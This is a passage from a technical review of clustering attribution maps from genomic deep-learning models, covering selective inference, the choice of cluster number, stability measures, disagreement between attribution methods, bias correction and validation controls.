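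Clustering half of the sequences and testing on the other half does not give a valid test. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) clustered half of a set of pure noise and assigned each point in the other half to a cluster by its nearest neighbours. A standard test on the second half still found differences far too often. Although the new points are independent of the old ones, their own values determine which cluster they join. With the random numbers, a split at zero learned from the first 5,000 is also applied to the other 5,000, and again gives averages of ±0.80. If there are two maps of the same sequence, one can be used to choose the cluster and the other to calculate the score.

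Where there is only one set of scores, Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, split each number into two independent parts. For a normally distributed score *x* whose error has standard deviation σ, one can draw a random number *z* with mean 0 and standard deviation σ/2 and use

*x*/2 + *z* and *x*/2 − *z*.

Both parts contain half of *x*, which gives them a covariance of σ²/4, and they contain *z* with opposite signs, which contributes −σ²/4. These cancel, so one part can be used to form the clusters and the other to compute the averages. The method depends on knowing σ. If the user assumes half the true value, the parts have a correlation of 0.6, and clusters formed from pure noise would still have noticeably different averages. Attribution errors at neighbouring positions may also be correlated, and thinning would then require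 knowing all those correlations. Using a second network requires fewer assumptions but more computation.

Statisticians have also developed tests that account for the double use of the data, known as double dipping. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces warnings about the practice back to the 1940s and reports that it remains common in genomics and neuroscience. Gao and colleagues' test compares the observed difference only with differences that would have led to the same clusters. In one of their examples, two cluster means are 4 units apart, and the algorithm would have found the same clusters at any distance of at least 2.8. The test therefore measures how unusual 4 is among distances of at least 2.8, whereas a standard test would compare it with all distances, including those near zero. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, provide a test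 of this kind for *k*-means. Chen and Gao (2023), in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, provide one that tests a single feature at a time, which in an attribution map would be one letter at one position.

Passing such a test shows that the averages differ, but not that the maps fall into separate types. If a site's true contribution varied smoothly from weak to strong, cutting the range in the middle would give two clusters with different averages, and a second network would confirm the difference. The binding measurements for the protein Hnf4a may be such a case, because Seitz and colleagues found that its maps formed a continuous range of binding strengths and arrangements. A range like that has no correct number of clusters, and the number chosen only determines how finely the clusters describe the data.

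### Too few clusters and too many

The trade-off is easier to see in an invented library with known groups. It has 1,000 variants, each with a map of 100 scores. There are two binding sites, A and B, each four letters long, and the variants fall into four equal groups: both sites intact, only A, only B, and neither. Before any error is added, the score is 2 at each letter of an intact A site, 1 at each letter of an intact B site, and 0 everywhere else. Every score then has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3.

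With two clusters, the algorithm separates the variants by site A, which is stronger. Half of the variants in each cluster have site B, so its letters average 0.5 in both, and a reader of the logos could mistake B for a weak site present in every variant. With 200 clusters, each cluster averages only five maps, and the random error of that average is 0.13, compared with 0.02 for four clusters.

The number of clusters can be chosen by checking how well a second network's maps of the same sequences fit the cluster averages. The fit of the maps that formed the clusters cannot be used for this, because it improves with every split. The table gives the average squared distance between a map and its cluster average, first for the maps that formed the clusters and then for the second network's maps. The values are calculated assuming that the networks' errors are independent and that any splits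 beyond four clusters are random.

| Number of clusters | Distance for the same maps | Distance for the second network's maps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.99 | 14.01 |
| 2 | 9.98 | 10.02 |
| 4 | 8.96 | 9.04 |
| 8 | 8.93 | 9.07 |
| 50 | 8.55 | 9.45 |
| 200 | 7.20 | 10.80 |

As clusters are added, the distance for the same maps keeps falling, while the distance for the second network's maps is smallest at four clusters. The two columns diverge more when the extra splits follow the noise than when they are random. Neufeld and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data with 4 and 10 true clusters. When they reused the data, the error kept falling as they added clusters, but with thinned data, the average error over 2,000 simulations was lowest at the correct number.

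In this example, using eight clusters instead of four makes the averages only slightly worse, but using two makes them much worse. With a large library, it is therefore safer to start with somewhat too many clusters and look for neighbours with nearly the same average. The extra noise matters even less if the errors are correlated. With *r* = 0.2 and *s* = 1, going from 100 maps per cluster to 10 only raises the remaining error from 0.46 to 0.53. But more clusters also make chance patterns more likely, so this approach works best when the averages come from a second set of maps.

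Another way to choose the number of clusters is to test each merger in a hierarchical clustering tree. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (Wu, Bien and Panigrahi, 2025) modifies the algorithm to pick each pair of clusters to merge at random, strongly favoring close pairs, instead of always merging the closest two. Because the probability of every choice is known, the method can calculate a *P*-value that accounts for how the data were used to form the clusters. The procedure starts with single points and stops at the first merger that the test rejects. The probability that it keeps the true groups apart but reports too many clusters is at most a level the user sets, such as 5%. In the paper's simulations, the method did better than standard clustering combined with the gap statistic, a popular rule for choosing the number of clusters. The guarantee assumes independent errors of equal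 size in every score, which real attribution maps are unlikely to satisfy.

### Measuring stability

Stability is the degree to which an algorithm finds the same clusters when the data change slightly. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes the general method for measuring it. The user makes several altered copies of the data, for instance by drawing random subsets or adding noise, then clusters each copy and measures how well the results agree.

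A common measure of agreement is the adjusted Rand index, which counts pairs of maps. Let *S* be the number of pairs that are together in both clusterings, *P* the number together in the first, *Q* the number together in the second, and *T* the total number of pairs. If the labels were random, the expected value of *S* would be *E* = *PQ*/*T*. The index is

(*S* − *E*) / (½(*P* + *Q*) − *E*).

Suppose two random subsets of a library have 100 maps in common, and each run divides these maps into two clusters of 50. Between the runs, 45 maps from each cluster stay together and 5 move to the other cluster. There are 4,950 pairs in total. Each clustering puts 2,450 of them together, and 2,000 are together in both. The expected number is 2,450²/4,950, or about 1,213, so the index is

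(2,000 − 1,213) / (2,450 − 1,213) ≈ 0.64.

An adjusted Rand index of 0.64 can thus mean that nine in ten maps stayed in the same cluster. The unadjusted index, the share of all pairs of maps on which the two clusterings agree, would be 0.82, but it overstates the agreement because even random labels would score about 0.5.

A stable clustering can still have the wrong number of clusters. In the invented library with sites A and B, clustering the two networks' maps separately would give an index of about 1.00 with either two or four clusters, about 0.42 with eight, and about 0.06 with fifty. Stability therefore rules out eight but does not help choose between two and four. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues, 2020) discusses this weakness and proposes a second condition, that no cluster should contain a stable split of its own. Its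 method clusters each cluster again, measures the stability of the result, and subtracts it from the stability of the original clustering. If each cluster in the invented library is split in two, the score is near 0 for two clusters, because both still contain a clear division by site B, and near 1 for four. The paper also compares 16 ways of measuring agreement, of which the adjusted Rand index did best.

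Clustering random subsets is a weak test of the number of clusters when the library is large. Mourer and colleagues point out that with enough data, every subset gives nearly the same clusters, even when the number of clusters is wrong. They recommend adding noise instead, and trying a range of strengths because no single strength is obviously right. For attribution maps, retraining the network avoids having to choose a noise strength, because the maps then change by about as much as they really vary between networks.

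Stability scores also need to be compared with scores from data that have no clusters, because results become less stable as the number of clusters grows, even in such data. Von Luxburg describes scrambling each dimension separately. For maps, this means shuffling the score of each letter at each position among the maps. Shuffling preserves the distribution of every score but removes the tendency of the scores of a motif's letters to rise and fall together. It also removes any correlation between errors at neighbouring positions, so real maps may look more clustered than the scrambled ones merely because their noise is correlated.

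### Showing the spread beside the average

A logo of averages hides how much the maps in a cluster differ. In the two-cluster version of the invented library, the cluster with site A intact would have these values:

| Letter | Average score | Standard deviation between maps |
|---|---|---|
| In site A | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| In site B | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Elsewhere | 0.0 | 0.30 |

If B were a weak site in every variant, its letters would have the same standard deviation as the rest, 0.30. Their higher standard deviation shows that the cluster combines different maps. The scores of any two letters in B also correlate at about 0.74 within the cluster, because the site is either intact or broken as a whole. If the extra spread came from unrelated errors at single letters, the correlation would be near zero. Plotting the standard error instead of the standard deviation would hide this mixture. With 500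 maps, the standard error is only 0.03 for the letters in B, so the average of two different patterns would look very precise.

Seitz and colleagues plot the range of predictions in each cluster, or of measured binding scores where there is no model. A narrow range shows that the variants have similar activity, but they may reach it through different binding sites. Readers therefore need the spread of the attribution scores at each position to judge whether one logo can represent the whole cluster.

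## Errors that clustering inherits from the attributions

Averaging the maps in a cluster does not remove the errors they all share. Some come from the attribution formula, and others from the network or the experiment that supplied its training data.

### Different rules with the same map

An attribution map gives each position its own score, as if the output were a sum of separate contributions. Seitz and colleagues name this additivity assumption as a limit of SEAM. To see what it can hide, compare three rules, where *a* and *b* again show whether motifs A and B are present (1) or absent (0):

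- both motifs are necessary: *f* = *ab*
- either motif is enough: *f* = min(1, *a* + *b*)
- each motif adds half: *f* = (*a* + *b*)/2

When both motifs are present, every rule outputs 1, and integrated gradients with a baseline of (0,0) assigns 0.5 to each motif. The second rule is the either-motif example, which gave these same attributions. For *ab*, the derivative with respect to *a* is *b*, which rises from 0 to 1 along the path and averages ½. For (*a* + *b*)/2, the derivative is always ½. If a network applied different rules to different enhancers, the enhancers with both motifs intact could have identical maps and fall into one cluster.

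The rules differ once a motif is missing. Each cell of the table gives the output, followed by the scores of A and B.

| Motifs present | Both are necessary | Either is enough | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 (0.5, 0.5) | 1 (0.5, 0.5) | 1 (0.5, 0.5) |
| A only | 0 (0, 0) | 1 (1, 0) | 0.5 (0.5, 0) |
| B only | 0 (0, 0) | 1 (0, 1) | 0.5 (0, 0.5) |
| Neither | 0 (0, 0) | 0 (0, 0) | 0 (0, 0) |
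| Interaction *I*(AB) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A mutagenesis library contains all four kinds of variant, so SEAM can recover the interaction by comparing their maps, even though each map is additive. Seitz and colleagues therefore say that mapping mutated sequences incorporates higher-order interactions, but warn that SEAM can overlook some. TF-MoDISco cannot make this comparison because it cuts each seqlet out of its sequence and usually works with natural sequences, where nobody has removed one motif and left everything else unchanged.

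SEAM misses interactions that depend on changes absent from its library. The library has no insertions or deletions, so SEAM reveals little about how the effect of two sites depends on the distance between them. It also cannot detect an interaction with a site outside the mutated stretch. Many sites produce too many combinations to separate. Ten sites can be intact or broken in 1,024 ways, but the software makes 200 clusters by default.

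Different combinations of sites can also have the same map. If both motifs are necessary, variants that have lost A, B, or both have blank maps and end up in one cluster. With eight-letter motifs and a 10% mutation rate, only A would be intact in 30% of that cluster, only B in another 30%, and neither in the remaining 40%. The interaction estimate would still be right, because the output is 0 in all three cases, but the cluster would mix three combinations of sites.

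Averaging a million maps of intact sequences would still give 0.5 and 0.5 under every rule. Adding variants does help when a combination of mutations is rare, and adding clusters helps when the library contains the combination but the clustering has merged it with another combination.

### Scoring pairs of positions

Second-order attributions score pairs of positions. Nagai and colleagues describe several ways to compute them. Second-order in silico mutagenesis (ISM) changes two letters separately and then together, and computes

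*f*(both changed) − *f*(only *i* changed) − *f*(only *j* changed) + *f*(*x*).

This is SEAM's interaction formula applied to individual letters. A 249-letter enhancer has 30,876 pairs of positions and nine ways to change each pair, so it has about 278,000 double mutants, compared with 747 single ones. Scoring the double mutants of 100,000 variants would take almost 28 billion predictions. The maps would also be about 500 times larger and therefore harder to cluster. Seitz and colleagues suggest second-order maps as an extension of SEAM, but they cluster only first-order maps.

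Hessian methods use the second derivatives,

∂²*f*(*x*)/∂*x*ᵢ∂*x*ⱼ,

which take less computation but can be blank for the same reason as a saliency map. With both motifs present, the second derivative is 1 for *ab* but 0 for min(1, *a* + *b*), because the output is flat there. A network that consists only of weighted sums and ReLUs is made of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Users then have to smooth the network or measure the effect of larger changes.

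DFIM (deep feature interaction maps) mutates one feature, recomputes the attribution map, and records which other scores change. In the table, removing motif A lowers B's score from 0.5 to 0 if both are necessary, raises it to 1 if either is enough, and leaves it at 0.5 if each adds half. Comparing SEAM's clusters with and without A gives the same information, averaged over many variants.

A nonzero pair score does not always mean that two sites interact. Suppose the output requires two eight-letter sites, and any mutation in a site destroys it. Second-order ISM then gives a score of 1 to every pair among the 16 letters, whether the letters are in the same site or different ones. A reader could easily mistake the two sites for one long site.

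Pair scores can also be nonzero when the mutations' contributions are additive. Suppose the output is max(0, φ), where φ is a sum that starts at 1 and drops by 1 with each of two mutations. Either mutation alone brings the output to 0, and adding the other cannot lower it further, so the pair score is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. SQUID's curve avoids this problem, and Nagai and colleagues note that its surrogate can also include pair terms.

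Another ambiguity comes from one-hot encoding. For example, a model might score each letter and each pair of letters at positions 5 and 6. Adding 1 to every pair score involving an A at position 5 and subtracting 1 from that A's own score leaves every prediction unchanged, because a sequence with that A has exactly one letter at position 6 and so uses exactly one of the raised pair scores. Gauge fixing removes this freedom by imposing a rule, such as requiring the pair scores to average zero over the letters at each position. Nagai and colleagues recommend it for separating additive effects from interactions, and also mention DIAMOND, a statistical framework for testing interactions.

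### Five methods, three networks, five proteins

In the ICML paper *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) measured how much the choice of attribution method matters. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers on interpretable machine learning in genomics and related fields, and found that 86% used only one interpretation method.

For their own experiment, they took three large networks that other groups had already trained on DNA (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3) and trained them further to predict the binding of five proteins. They then computed maps with DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, ISM, LIME and the categorical Jacobian, which measures how a change at one position affects the letters that a network predicts at other positions.

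ISM and LIME had the highest rank correlation of any two methods, 0.373 when averaged over all the networks and proteins. Integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian had the lowest, −0.021. Zhou and colleagues also compared the 20 highest-scoring positions in each map using the ordinary Jaccard similarity. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had the highest similarity, 0.494.

These figures make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it is. Most letters in a long sequence hardly matter, and their ranking is largely noise. If two methods agreed perfectly on the top 20 of 500 positions and ranked the rest at random, their rank correlation would be only about 0.12. The Jaccard similarity of 0.494 means that about 13 of the top 20 positions are shared, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as agreement on fewer than half. The categorical Jacobian explains predicted letters instead of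 predicted binding, so there is little reason to expect it to match the other methods. The averages also include DNABERT-2's maps for the protein MAX, whose binding it predicted with an accuracy of only 0.587.

Even so, the best pair still disagreed on about seven of the top 20 positions, which could change the apparent edges of a motif. Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the maps found binding sites listed in UniBind, a database of experimentally supported sites. In each map, they took the stretch of the known motif's length with the highest total score and measured how much it overlapped the motif. The table gives the results for Nucleotide Transformer v3.

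| Protein | Why they chose it | Prediction accuracy | Overlap with the listed site |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | long, clear motif | 0.950 | median above 0.5 for every method |
| MAX | clear motif | 0.885 | medians mostly 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | motif of about six letters | 0.941 | medians mostly 0.2 to 0.4, but near 0 for the categorical Jacobian |
| SP1 | binds GC-rich DNA | 0.872 | near 0 for most sequences |
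| TBP | binds AT-rich DNA | 0.853 | near 0 for most sequences |

MAX was supposed to be an easy case, so its result counts against the methods, the network or both. The results for SP1 and TBP are harder to interpret. Only 2,313 of the 44,042 TBP sequences had a listed site, compared with 42,736 of 103,518 for CTCF. A network trained mostly on sequences without a listed site may have learned to predict TBP binding from something else, in which case a faithful map would not highlight the site.

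Zhou and colleagues checked the maps against the networks by masking letters in order of importance, replacing each with the neutral symbol N, and recording the predicted probability of binding. A low average probability means that masking the top-scoring letters quickly lowered the prediction. Integrated gradients did best for most proteins. For SP1 and TBP, the average stayed close to 1 with every method. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no method reliably found the features behind these predictions. But the result could also mean that the network gives high probabilities to heavily masked sequences, in which case even a perfect ranking would fail this test.

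If some of the disagreement between individual maps in the audit comes from random error, clustering would reduce it. Clustering would not remove differences between the formulas. For example, when either of two motifs is enough to produce the model's full output, ISM gives each motif zero and integrated gradients gives each half the credit. The two methods' averages would still differ with more maps or more clusters of the same intact sequences.

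The methods agreed much better in the SEAM study than in the audit. Seitz and colleagues mostly used networks built for a particular kind of experiment, and they averaged many related maps. Either difference could explain the better agreement, and nobody seems to have repeated the audit on cluster averages.

The kind of network also restricts which methods work. Layer-wise relevance propagation does not transfer directly to transformers such as DNABERT-2, because its usual rules do not handle the nonlinearities in their attention layers. In 2026, researchers applied an adapted version, AttnLRP, to DNABERT-2 on two classification tasks and compared the maps with those of a convolutional network trained on the same data. They appear to have found that the two networks gave comparable biological insight. This is encouraging for AttnLRP, but two networks trained on the same data can also make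 the same mistake.

### What TF-MoDISco made of noisy maps

In one of their simulations, Tseng and colleagues started from sequences of 500 random letters. They planted a TAL1 motif in 37.5% of the positive sequences, a GATA1 motif in another 37.5%, and both motifs, seven to nine letters apart, in the remaining 25%. They discarded backgrounds that contained a good match, since more than 12% of random backgrounds would contain a perfect six-letter GATA site.

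They trained a small convolutional network on these sequences and showed maps of five of them made with integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and ISM. The motif was hard to locate in any of the maps, and the methods sometimes disagreed on whether a planted motif raised or lowered the output. The figure's caption calls the network's accuracy near-perfect, but the results table gives 83.8%, so the maps may be messy partly because of what the network failed to learn.

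Some disagreement between the methods is also correct here. A sequence is positive if it contains at least one of the motifs, so ISM should give both motifs scores near zero when they occur together. The other two methods should not. This cannot explain disagreement in the three quarters of positive sequences that contain only one motif.

Tseng and colleagues then ran TF-MoDISco on the DeepSHAP scores. The table compares TF-MoDISco's output with ARGMINN's. ARGMINN is their own network, and its motifs can be read from its first layer. Similarity is −log₁₀ of a corrected *P*-value for the match, so higher is better.

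| Result | TF-MoDISco | ARGMINN |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns matching TAL1 | 10 | 1 |
| Patterns matching GATA1 | 3 | 1 |
| Patterns matching neither | 7 | 0 |
| Similarity of the best TAL1 pattern | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Similarity of the best GATA1 pattern | 5.7 | 7.9 |

TF-MoDISco recovered both motifs from maps in which a person could hardly see them, and its best TAL1 pattern was about as accurate as ARGMINN's. But its list had at least 20 patterns for two motifs. Someone who did not know which motifs had been planted might merge the duplicates but would still have seven false motifs to explain. In the other five simulations, every planted motif also matched something on TF-MoDISco's list, but 2 to 13 patterns matched no planted motif.

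Another experiment by Tseng and colleagues suggests that the network may also contribute to the false patterns, which they blame partly on the attribution scores. They trained an ordinary network to recognise the motif of the protein SPI1 with 88% accuracy. When they then wrote sequences that lacked the motif but contained short strings that strongly activated the network's filters, accuracy fell to 55%. A faithful map of that network should highlight such strings, and TF-MoDISco would correctly report them as patterns the network uses.

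Using more seqlets would make each average smoother and might reveal rare motifs that the limit of 10,000 seqlets had hidden, but it would not remove a false pattern that recurs in the maps. Using more clusters would probably add duplicates. Better maps or a better network would help more, and Tseng and colleagues chose to replace the network.

### Building the motifs into the network

ARGMINN's first layer has a small number of filters, eight in the TAL1 and GATA1 simulation, and each filter scans the sequence for one pattern. Training penalizes filters that respond to overlapping letters, which discourages them from learning the same motif or parts of it. The later layers use attention to combine the matches. They always read from the first layer's output, so a high attention score identifies a position in the sequence and the filter that matched there. Users can therefore list motifs and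 their locations without computing or clustering attribution maps.

Some interpretable networks still have the additivity problem. ExplaiNN, an earlier design, scores each motif and adds up the weighted scores. Tseng and colleagues prove that it cannot learn a rule under which a sequence is positive if it contains motifs A and B, or C and D, and negative if it contains any other pair of the four. Each motif occurs in one of the two positive pairs and two of the four negative pairs, so the average total score is the same for positive and negative pairs, and no threshold can separate them. ARGMINN can learn such rules because its later layers combine motifs.

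ARGMINN's accuracy was higher than the ordinary network's in all six simulations and within one percentage point of it on five real datasets. The ordinary networks were small and all predicted yes-or-no labels, so the result does not show that ARGMINN could match a large model that predicts detailed profiles.

The advantage in finding motifs is also less certain on real data. In one dataset of DNA accessibility in liver cancer cells, TF-MoDISco found the CTCF motif 25 times and missed five motif families that ARGMINN found. But Tseng and colleagues drew the list of relevant motifs from the results of the methods they were comparing, so the list included any motif that only ARGMINN found, as long as the literature supported it. When they checked individual CTCF sites against measured footprints, 29% of ARGMINN's sites overlapped a footprint, compared with 40% for a scan with TF-MoDISco's motifs.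 Each approach found fewer than 4% of the footprints.

ARGMINN makes a model easier to interpret but cannot correct biases in the experimental data. It would learn an enzyme's sequence preference as readily as a transcription factor's motif, and would probably display it more clearly. It also does not help explain an existing network.

### Correcting for the enzyme

Tn5's cutting preference is the clearest example of a bias that a faithful map will show. Pampari and colleagues measured how strongly such preferences affect a network by inserting an enzyme's preferred short sequences into many random backgrounds and averaging the predicted profiles. Tn5's preferred sequences distorted the profiles orders of magnitude more than DNase I's did.

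ChromBPNet corrects for this in two stages, which *DNA-aware evaluation and debiasing of sequence-to-function models* describes in detail:

1. A small network learns the enzyme's preference from regions with very few cuts, below the lowest 1% of the totals in accessible regions.
2. The small network's parameters are then frozen, and a much larger network trains alongside it on accessible regions.
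3. The program adds the two networks' logits at each position before converting them to shares of the profile. It also adds their predicted totals.

Adding logits multiplies their effects on the shares. Suppose the enzyme's preference alone would produce twice as many cuts at one position as at another, and the experiment shows six times as many. The small network supplies the factor of two, and the larger one only has to learn the remaining factor of three. After training, users remove the small network and compute maps from the larger one.

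The correction can fail if the small network learns too little of Tn5's bias, because the large network then learns the rest. *Epigenomic landscape of single vascular cells reflects developmental origin and disease risk* tested for this by placing Tn5's preferred sequence in random DNA and running the large network alone. Any model that gave a single position more than 0.002 of the profile was retrained. An even profile over 1,000 positions would give each 0.001, so the limit was twice the average.

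The small network can also learn a transcription factor's motif. The large network is then less likely to learn that motif, and a real binding site may fade from the maps. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* used DeepLIFT to check that its small network had learned Tn5 motifs but no transcription factor motifs. That network was trained on one type of heart cell and used for 1,015 models of 203 cell types. This is reasonable if Tn5's sequence preference is the same in every cell type, but any mistake in the small network would affect all the models.

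Motif discovery is useful for checking the correction. In *FOSL2 regulates endothelial cell state and chromatin accessibility in systemic sclerosis*, the motifs from the small network resembled Tn5's preference, but those from the corrected network did not. This is good evidence that no strong Tn5 bias remained, though a weak or diffuse bias might not form a motif.

More ATAC-seq data would not help a network that isn't corrected for the enzyme's bias. More clusters can help a little by keeping the enzyme's pattern separate from real motifs, so that a reader can recognise and discard it. The correction works because researchers knew about the bias and could observe it almost in isolation in some regions. It would not remove a bias that appears only in accessible DNA.

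### When composition is enough

Base composition is harder to deal with because it does not form a distinct pattern. Suppose a network predicts SP1 binding by adding 0.1 for every G or C and subtracting 0.1 for every A or T. A faithful map of this network gives 0.1 to each G and C, so the SP1 site scores no higher than any other GC-rich stretch of the same length. The highest-scoring stretch will rarely be the listed site, as Zhou and colleagues found.

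Clustering could make this mistake look like a learned motif. The highest-scoring windows would be runs of Gs and Cs, and their average might match SP1's motif in a database because that motif also consists mainly of Gs and Cs. Adding more seqlets would make the average cleaner and the match more convincing, even though the network would have learned nothing about the motif.

Zhou and colleagues matched their negative sequences to the positives by chromosome and length, but do not mention matching them for GC content. A network could therefore have used GC content to tell the two groups apart. This could plausibly explain the poor results on SP1 and TBP, but the experiment does not establish it.

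The evidence is more direct for genomic language models, which learn from DNA without measurements of its activity. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) evaluated five such models on sequences in which additional elements could compensate for a broken one. It found that the models were responding to a high share of As and Ts, which happened to accompany the compensating elements. HyenaDNA therefore seemed to recognise the compensation, but in comparisons of correctly placed elements with scrambled ones, the five models scored between 0.40 and 0.52, about what guessing would give. An attribution map could be entirely faithful to such a model and still show nothing about how the elements work.

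Changing the composition of the test sequences can expose this kind of shortcut. Tseng and colleagues trained networks on simulated backgrounds with 50% GC content and tested them on backgrounds ranging from 5% to 95%. ARGMINN's accuracy fell least, which suggests that it relied more on the motifs than the other networks did.

If positive and negative sequences differ in composition, a network can separate them by counting letters, which can add a diffuse signal to the maps. The usual remedy is to choose negatives with the same composition as the positives. More training data helps only if it breaks the link between composition and label, and more clusters do not help when every map contains the same diffuse signal. However, if GC content does affect how a protein binds, matching the negatives prevents the network from learning that effect, so it will be missing from every map.

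## Testing whether a cluster describes the model

Tests can expose many of the errors that clusters inherit from attribution maps, but few published studies run them. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 3,575 papers, 86% of which used only one interpretation method. Nearly half of the papers relied on visual inspection to validate their results, and about 100 (2.81%) included laboratory tests. Most presented one to three successful examples, usually without saying how many others the researchers had examined. A language model extracted the survey data, and one author who checked 100 of the papers by hand agreed with it 98% of the time. The survey covers every kind of interpretation, so validation could be better or worse in studies that cluster maps.

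### Matching a pattern to a motif database

After running TF-MoDISco, researchers commonly look up each pattern in a database of known motifs. *Quantifying similarity between motifs* (Gupta, Stamatoyannopoulos and colleagues, 2007) introduced Tomtom, a program that does this by measuring how similar two motifs are. A match's *q*-value is the share of false matches to expect among all matches at least that good. Tseng and colleagues accepted matches with *q*-values up to 0.5, so half of them could be due to chance. They then checked the candidate matches for their real datasets against the literature.

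A good match means that the pattern's letters resemble a known motif more closely than chance would explain. The network still may not depend on that motif, because a network that only counts Gs and Cs can produce a pattern that matches SP1's. The match doesn't identify the protein either, since related proteins often have nearly the same motif. Some JASPAR entries also come from clustered contribution scores, so a match with one of them may partly reflect an error that both analyses share. A missing match is weak evidence against a pattern, because many transcription factors still have no known motif.

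### Tests that need only predictions

The quickest test takes minutes and needs no maps. The user compares the network's predictions for real sequences with its predictions for shuffled or random ones. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, did this with networks trained on the five proteins that Zhou and colleagues had studied. The CTCF network passed, with average scores of 0.797 for real binding sequences and 0.303 for random letters. The TBP network scored random letters higher (0.983) than real sequences (0.745), so a motif cluster from it would be suspect even if its logo looked sharp. One plausible reason for the high score is that random letters contain far more CG pairs than most human DNA, as do many of the promoters where TBP binds.

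In the next test, the user edits the cluster's pattern. Nagai and colleagues describe removing a feature to test whether it is necessary, and inserting it into randomised sequences to test whether it is sufficient. To test necessity, the user replaces the pattern in each member sequence with random letters and measures how far the prediction falls. Any edit can change a prediction, so the user also replaces an equally long stretch elsewhere in the same sequence. The pattern passes if replacing it lowers the prediction clearly more than replacing the other stretch does.

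Deletion and insertion can give opposite results for the same pattern. The table uses the three earlier rules for motifs A and B, which all produce the same integrated gradients map when both motifs are present.

| Rule | Score of A in the map | Fall after deleting A when both are present | Rise after inserting A when neither is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
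| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A pattern that fails one of the two tests may therefore still matter to the network, and the two results together indicate which rule applies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses the either-is-enough rule for two internal parts of a network, A and B, that copy the same input. An explanation containing only A, only B or both reproduces the normal outputs perfectly, and preferring the shortest explanation doesn't decide between A and B. Setting each part separately distinguishes the three explanations, because only the one with both parts predicts all the results.

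The choice of replacement letters also matters. Many researchers delete letters by replacing them with the neutral symbol N, but a network may respond to the Ns themselves. Han and Kim's CTCF network gave an input consisting only of Ns a score of 0.596, above the threshold for predicting binding. When they masked positions in order of importance, the average score fell from 0.676 to 0.555, then rose to 0.767 by the time a quarter of the sequence was masked. Masking also changes how DNABERT-2 divides a sequence into tokens of several letters. Masking 100 of 512 letters increased the number of tokens from about 112 to 253. Random letters largely avoid both problems if the user averages over several replacements and checks that none creates a new motif.

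### Inserting the pattern into many sequences

Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, turned the insertion test into a measurement. For *N* background sequences *x*ₙ, the global importance of a pattern is

(1/*N*) Σ [*f*(*x*ₙ with the pattern) − *f*(*x*ₙ)].

Averaging over many backgrounds cancels the influence of the other contents of any one sequence. Koo and colleagues used 1,000 RNA sequences of 41 letters as backgrounds. They drew these in seven ways, including shuffles and samples of real sequences, to check that the choice of background did not determine the result.

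Their main example was a network that predicted how strongly the protein RBFOX1 binds RNA. They inserted every possible six-letter word, and UGCAUG, the protein's known motif, had the highest global importance. The importance of the motif's single-letter variants correlated with laboratory measurements of binding. Each additional copy of the motif raised the prediction by roughly the same amount, but the effect weakened when two copies were very close together.

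An insertion test can explain scores that look like noise. The maps from a network for another protein, VTS1, had scattered scores beside the motif. Koo and colleagues inserted the motif into sequences designed to fold into a hairpin, and the network's prediction was higher when the motif was in the hairpin's loop than when it was in the stem. The scattered scores may therefore reflect the letters that form the hairpin, in which case averaging them away would remove something the network had learned.

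Global importance still describes only the network, so a pattern that comes from a bias in the experiment would pass the insertion test. In nearly all of the 244 experiments that Koo and colleagues modelled, a run of Gs and Cs near one end of the RNA changed the prediction. They don't know why, and they note that several steps of the experiment could have caused it.

A cluster's average is not itself a sequence, so the user also has to decide what to insert. *TSPTFBS 2.0*, a study of plant transcription factors, took the sequence that best matched each TF-MoDISco motif and inserted it at five positions in 1,000 sequences without a binding site. The best match may be stronger than any real site, so a random sample of the cluster's own seqlets is worth inserting too. Scrambled copies of these seqlets are a suitable comparison. If they raise the prediction as much as the originals, the network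 is responding to the seqlets' composition rather than the order of their letters.

### Running the pipeline where there is nothing to find

Control runs take longer because they repeat the attribution and the clustering. One control runs the trained network on dinucleotide-shuffled sequences, with the same settings and number of seqlets. If the real sequences give 30 patterns and the shuffled ones give 4, most of the patterns depend on something that shuffling destroys. If the shuffled ones give 25, the list of patterns from the real sequences is little evidence of motifs. A pattern that appears in both lists needs other evidence.

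Another control uses the same sequences but a network with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test for single maps, randomising the weights all at once or layer by layer. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some methods, such as guided backpropagation, were insensitive to what the network had learned. The review also describes a version that trains the network on shuffled labels, which takes more computation but gives weights of a more realistic size.

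Some clusters will appear even when a network's weights are random. By default, TF-MoDISco finds seqlets in any set of maps, and a random filter responds to some short sequences more than others, so the clusters may accurately describe the random network. The number of clusters and the sharpness of their logos are therefore not evidence of learning. To show learning, the trained network's patterns must differ from those of the random networks and affect its predictions more strongly.

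*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formula for this comparison. The user chooses a statistic, such as the effect of deleting a pattern divided by the spread of the network's outputs, and computes it for the trained network and for *B* random ones. The *P*-value is

(1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01. Testing 24 clusters at a corrected threshold of 0.05/24 would need at least 479 random networks. Comparing every cluster with the strongest cluster from each random network takes much less computation, because 20 networks are then enough for all 24 clusters.

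The baseline can make a large difference. In one of the paper's experiments, simple classifiers used the internal activity of BERT, a language model, to predict the sentiment of film reviews, and they did much better than guessing at every layer. But the test could not, at any layer, distinguish the trained BERT from 100 copies with random weights.

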